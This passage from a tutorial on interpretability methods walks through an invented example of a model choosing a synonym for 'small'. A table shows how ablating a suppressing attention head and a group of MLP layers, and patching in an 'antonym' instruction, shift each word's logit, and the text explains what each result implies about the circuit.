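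Their tests of the graphs are also coarse. They usually change several features at once and choose the layer where the effect is largest. A synonym study that chooses a layer this way should do so on one set of prompts and report the effect on another.

### An invented example

The numbers below are invented. They describe an imaginary model that answers `A synonym of "small" is "` with "little". A search has found a late attention head, H, and a group of earlier MLP layers, M. The table shows how each word's logit changes after three interventions:

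| Intervention | "small" | "Small" | "little" | "tiny" | "large" | "red" | What it means for the four designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace H with its control mean, with later components frozen | +2.0 | +1.1 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.3 | 0.0 | H suppresses "small"; rules out H as a single head that does both |
| Replace M with its control mean, with H frozen | −2.4 | −1.5 | −2.0 | −1.8 | −0.7 | 0.0 | Rules out suppression alone; supports promotion of the group followed by removal of "small" |
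| Insert activations for "antonym" at the word "synonym", with H frozen | −1.9 | −1.2 | −1.6 | −1.4 | +2.6 | 0.0 | Supports a signal from the instruction that changes what later components do |

The first row shows why the difference between "little" and "small" is not enough evidence that H promotes "little". Replacing H reduces the lead of "little" over "small" by 1.7, but it also raises "little" itself by 0.3, so H had been lowering "little" slightly. "Large" rises by the same amount, as expected if H writes something close to the negative of "small". If H also promoted synonyms of "small", replacing it would have lowered "little" and "tiny".

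Freezing matters in this row because the model may contain a second suppressing head. If that head's output could change, "small" might rise by only 0.6, and H would look much less important than it is.

In the second row, M promotes the source word as well as its synonyms. It raises "little" by 1.3 more than "large", so it promotes the right meaning, not just words about size. M and H together raise "small" by 0.4 and "little" by 1.7, a difference of 1.3. "Little" therefore ends up with the higher score unless the rest of the model puts "small" ahead by at least that much.

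If H had been free to change in the second row, it might have attended less to "small" once M stopped promoting it. "Small" might then have fallen by 1.2 instead of 2.4, and M would have seemed to promote the synonyms more than the source word.

The third row shows that the instruction affects which meaning the model promotes, but not which component responds to the instruction. To find out, researchers could repeat the intervention with M frozen as well. If "large" no longer rises, the signal works through M, and the model combines two of the designs. If "large" still rises by 2.6, the signal works through something the search missed.
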